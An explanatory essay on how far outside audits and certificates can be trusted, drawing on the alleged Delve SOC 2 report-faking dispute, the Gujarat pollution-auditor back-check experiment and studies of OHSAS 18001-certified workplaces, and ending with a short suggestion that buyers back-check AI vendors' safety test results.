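Buyers who can't judge a company's own account of its safety often rely on a certificate from an outside auditor instead. The auditor can see records and premises that the buyer can't, so the buyer should learn more from a certificate than from a policy or an annual report. Three cases suggest that whether this happens depends heavily on the arrangements behind the certificate: a dispute over the security reports of an American start-up's customers, an experiment with pollution audits in India, and a study of injuries at workplaces with a safety certificate.

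### What a SOC 2 report contains

A company that sells software to large businesses usually has to show them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of the company's security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. The company hires and pays the accountants. A Type II report covers how well particular safeguards worked over a set period, such as three months.

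The report begins with the auditor's opinion, followed by a signed statement from the company's managers and a description of its systems. It then lists each safeguard with the auditor's test and result. If a company claims that it deletes customers' data when they leave, for example, the auditor might pick several former customers and ask for the deletion records. The company writes the description, but the auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusions independently.

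Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that is meant to speed up this process. An anonymous customer who later accused the company of faking compliance said its sales staff had promised that AI would cut a customer's work from hundreds of hours to about ten.

### The allegations against Delve

A Delve customer published the accusations in March 2026 after comparing notes with people at other client companies. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to accounting firms that signed without checking. The evidence was mainly a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed that the spreadsheet had become public by mistake, but told customers that the claims about the audits were false.

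DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. This count is the source of the best-known claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, but one shared sentence doesn't show that whole documents match. DeepDelver also found other shared passages, including one with a grammatical mistake that appeared in 492 reports.

All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none. DeepDelver concedes that this is possible. But all 259 also stated that no customer had left and that no key role had changed significantly. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 would do so is only about 7% (0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.07). If each company's chance was 90%, the combined chance would be about one in 700 billion.

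Delve responded that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that customers can choose their auditor, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It described its pre-filled evidence as standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve also attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates.

Part of this defence is reasonable. Start-ups that rent servers from the same few providers need many of the same safeguards, and an auditor could describe the same test in the same words each time. But whether a customer has left depends on the company, so that information can't come from a template.

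A more serious weakness in the accusers' evidence is that the leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could have carried out the tests later and corrected the text. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found that only a digital signature had been added. DeepDelver says the same is true of every company in the spreadsheet, but shows the comparison for only a few.

Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its systems. In one, apparently a test, the company's name was "g". This suggests that Delve's software could produce a favourable opinion of a company that didn't exist, though not that an auditor would have signed it.

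DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to its customers. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account somewhat more believable, but the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver a reason to blame Delve.

Several Delve customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, have said they are moving to other platforms. The start-up investor Y Combinator has also parted ways with Delve, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Companies may leave because of bad publicity or good evidence, so their departures don't establish what the auditors did. Oliver, an accountant, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight of SOC 2 reports has not kept pace with demand, whether or not every accusation is accurate.

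### What a buyer could have noticed

If the final reports matched the drafts, buyers could have found some of the alleged faults by reading a single report. They could have found others only by comparing many reports or asking for the underlying evidence.

| Alleged fault | What a buyer needed to find it |
|---|---|
| The result for cyber insurance was about security incidents, not about whether the company had insurance | Any one of the 259 Type II reports |
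| One company claimed an audit of five areas, including privacy, but the auditor had tested only security | That company's report |
| No company had lost a customer | Many reports |
| Small changes in grammar appeared in every report after a certain date | Many reports, in date order |
| A company had not carried out the simulated attack on its systems that it claimed | A request for the test results |

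The insurance mistake suggests that nobody read the report carefully, but it doesn't prove the other tests were fake. The claim about customers looks unremarkable in one report, but it is almost impossible to believe when 259 reports make the same claim.

A buyer with several suppliers could make this comparison on a small scale. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published before the Delve accusations, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said any five reports from a template-based auditor would be the same except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, but a buyer can easily check whether O'Brien is right about a particular firm.

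Asking for evidence seems to have worked even without a comparison. DeepDelver writes that many customers never opened their company's report, while stricter ones asked for its risk assessment and the results of a simulated attack. The company had only run an automated scan, so it had no attack results to show, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. IANS recommends that companies pick five to ten safeguards at random, check that evidence for each exists, and ask what their auditor saw and when.

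The price could also have been a warning. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, a second security certificate and 200 hours of simulated attacks. At $50 an hour, the attacks alone would have cost $10,000.

### How Gujarat paid its pollution auditors

Low prices were also a clue that something was wrong with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the area studied, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little had probably not collected all the air and water samples they reported on.

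Gujarat had required these audits since 1996. Its rules limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

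1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a repeat measurement by a second party, used to test whether the first was honest. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
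4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the most accurate half got 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which readings the engineers would repeat. If each plant visit had an independent 20% chance, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of at least one back-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

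The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise back-checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under the two sets of rules.

### Fewer false readings, and less pollution

Under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, reported levels of fine particles in chimney smoke were unreliable. The auditors reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% as just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The back-checks found only 41% within the limit and 19% just below it.

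Auditors had two reasons to report a figure just under the limit. It spared the plant from punishment, and it stood out less than a very low figure. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

The table covers all the pollutants together. Its figures combine several of Duflo and colleagues' estimates, so they are approximate.

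| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Back-checks within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 81%. Random changes in pollution between an audit and a back-check would have produced errors in both directions, not a large excess of clean results.

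Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. A buyer who judged these firms by their qualifications could not have told which of their reports to believe.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants that had kept their own auditors. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the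 plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts and many still exceeded it. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because penalties rose steeply with pollution. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit could expect a letter or formal notice, and they changed little even though the regulator now had better information about them.

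Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing harm from pollution. They warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the researchers changed four things at once

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues also expected some of them to fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing results. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient ones would attract clients even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random still couldn't afford to do the work properly if the fee was less than it cost.

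Buyers may be able to pay for back-checks but can seldom decide who audits a supplier, so they can't assume that back-checks alone would cut false readings by 81%, or even by half.

In the study, reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, exactly when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that, after a surprise back-check at one of their clients, auditors became more accurate at plants that had hired them.

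The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might have found ways to influence the engineers who did the back-checks. The researchers had reduced this risk by using engineers from colleges that weren't allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients.

### Injuries at workplaces with an OHSAS 18001 certificate

Some certificates are informative even though the companies that hold them pay the certifier. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. It required certain processes and procedures but didn't set a maximum number of injuries, so a dangerous workplace could still earn the certificate.

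Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified workplaces in the United States were safer. According to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, they obtained the names and addresses of just over 1,300 certified workplaces from ten certification bodies. They looked for these workplaces in a mandatory government survey of injuries and illnesses. The analysis focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *HBS webinar insight report*.

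Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Certification itself also reduced the number of injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

To separate the two effects, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their records changed. For example, two matched workplaces might each start with 10 cases a year. If the uncertified one fell to 9 and the certified one to 7.2, the certified one would have 20% fewer cases than its match. The researchers would credit certification with preventing 1.8 cases, not 2.8, because the uncertified workplace also had one fewer case.

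Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A workplace might apply for the certificate because it has a new manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have reduced injuries anyway. The injury figures also come from employers. The study would understate the benefit of certification if certification led workplaces to record minor injuries more carefully, and overstate it if certification put workers under pressure not to report them.

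*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* found that workplaces that adopted the standard were already safer than others before certification and didn't improve further afterward. Their risk of severe accidents was 14% lower than that of other workplaces two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it. They may have been safer all along or improved while preparing for the certificate. The *COR Evaluation Report*, which evaluated a safety certificate in Alberta, Canada, likewise concluded that the certificate's audits were good at identifying firms with lower injury risk, but it couldn't confirm that certification had made those firms safer.

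BSI, which sells certificates, says the American research was able to "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation. That claim is too strong for one study of matched workplaces, especially when another study found no improvement after certification.

### Why a buyer can use either effect

A certificate can help a buyer choose a safer supplier whether or not certification itself improves safety. Suppose uncertified workplaces average 10 injuries a year, and those that decide to apply for a certificate average 9 beforehand. Certified workplaces will then average 7.2 if certification cuts injuries by 20%, or 9 if it has no effect, and both are below the uncertified average.

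The difference matters more to a regulator deciding whether to make the certificate compulsory. Once every workplace has one, it no longer identifies those that chose to apply, and only the 20% reduction remains. Large buyers could cause the same problem by demanding the certificate from every supplier, because careless firms would then have to apply too.

Selection can also favour less safe companies. *The Future in Focus*, from LRQA, another certification body, mentions earlier research in which organisations that chose certification had worse incident rates at the time, although those studies were much smaller. A company might apply because a run of accidents had damaged its reputation. Its certificate would then be a bad sign unless certification improved its safety enough.

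Even a good certificate is a weak predictor of one workplace's injuries in one year. If a certified workplace averages four injuries a year and an uncertified one averages five, and injuries happen at random, the certified one will have more injuries in about 31% of years. The certificate is more useful to a buyer with hundreds of suppliers than to a buyer choosing between two.

### Why the outcomes differed

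Conflicts of interest alone can't explain why OHSAS 18001 was informative and Gujarat's audits were not. Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. US defence contractors, for instance, choose and pay the firms that certify their cybersecurity.

One likely reason is that the schemes differed in who needed a certificate. Dirty plants in Gujarat had to file audits just as clean ones did, and they had more to gain from a false report. Similarly, an insecure software company needs a SOC 2 report to win large customers as much as a secure one does. OHSAS 18001 was voluntary, so careless firms could more easily do without it. Setting up the required procedures probably also cost less for firms that already managed safety well, which is the condition for a costly signal in Spence's theory.

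The evidence in these cases also differs. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated the auditors' measurements and found that many were false. Viswanathan and colleagues compared certificates with injuries, so they could show that certified workplaces were safer on average, but could not rule out that some certifiers had approved workplaces without the required procedures. With Delve, even proof that the auditors checked nothing would not show that its customers were insecure, since a company with excellent security could have received a worthless report.

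An auditor who visits the site has a better chance of learning what happens there, but a visit doesn't guarantee an accurate audit. Auditors in Gujarat were supposed to spend about a day at each plant in three seasons of the year, and many still reported false results. They also arranged their visits in advance, so plants had time to turn on their pollution controls before an audit but not before a surprise back-check.

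SOC 2 auditors rely heavily on documents from the company they audit. DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. An auditor could read such minutes closely and find nothing wrong, but might learn that the meeting never happened by asking a board member what was discussed.

Buyers of AI systems could back-check some claims. If a vendor's auditor reports the results of 50 safety tests on a model that anyone can use, a buyer could pay a second tester to repeat ten of them, chosen at random after the report comes out. A claim about how the company monitors models internally would be much harder to back-check, because the second tester would need the company's permission to look, as METR does at Anthropic.
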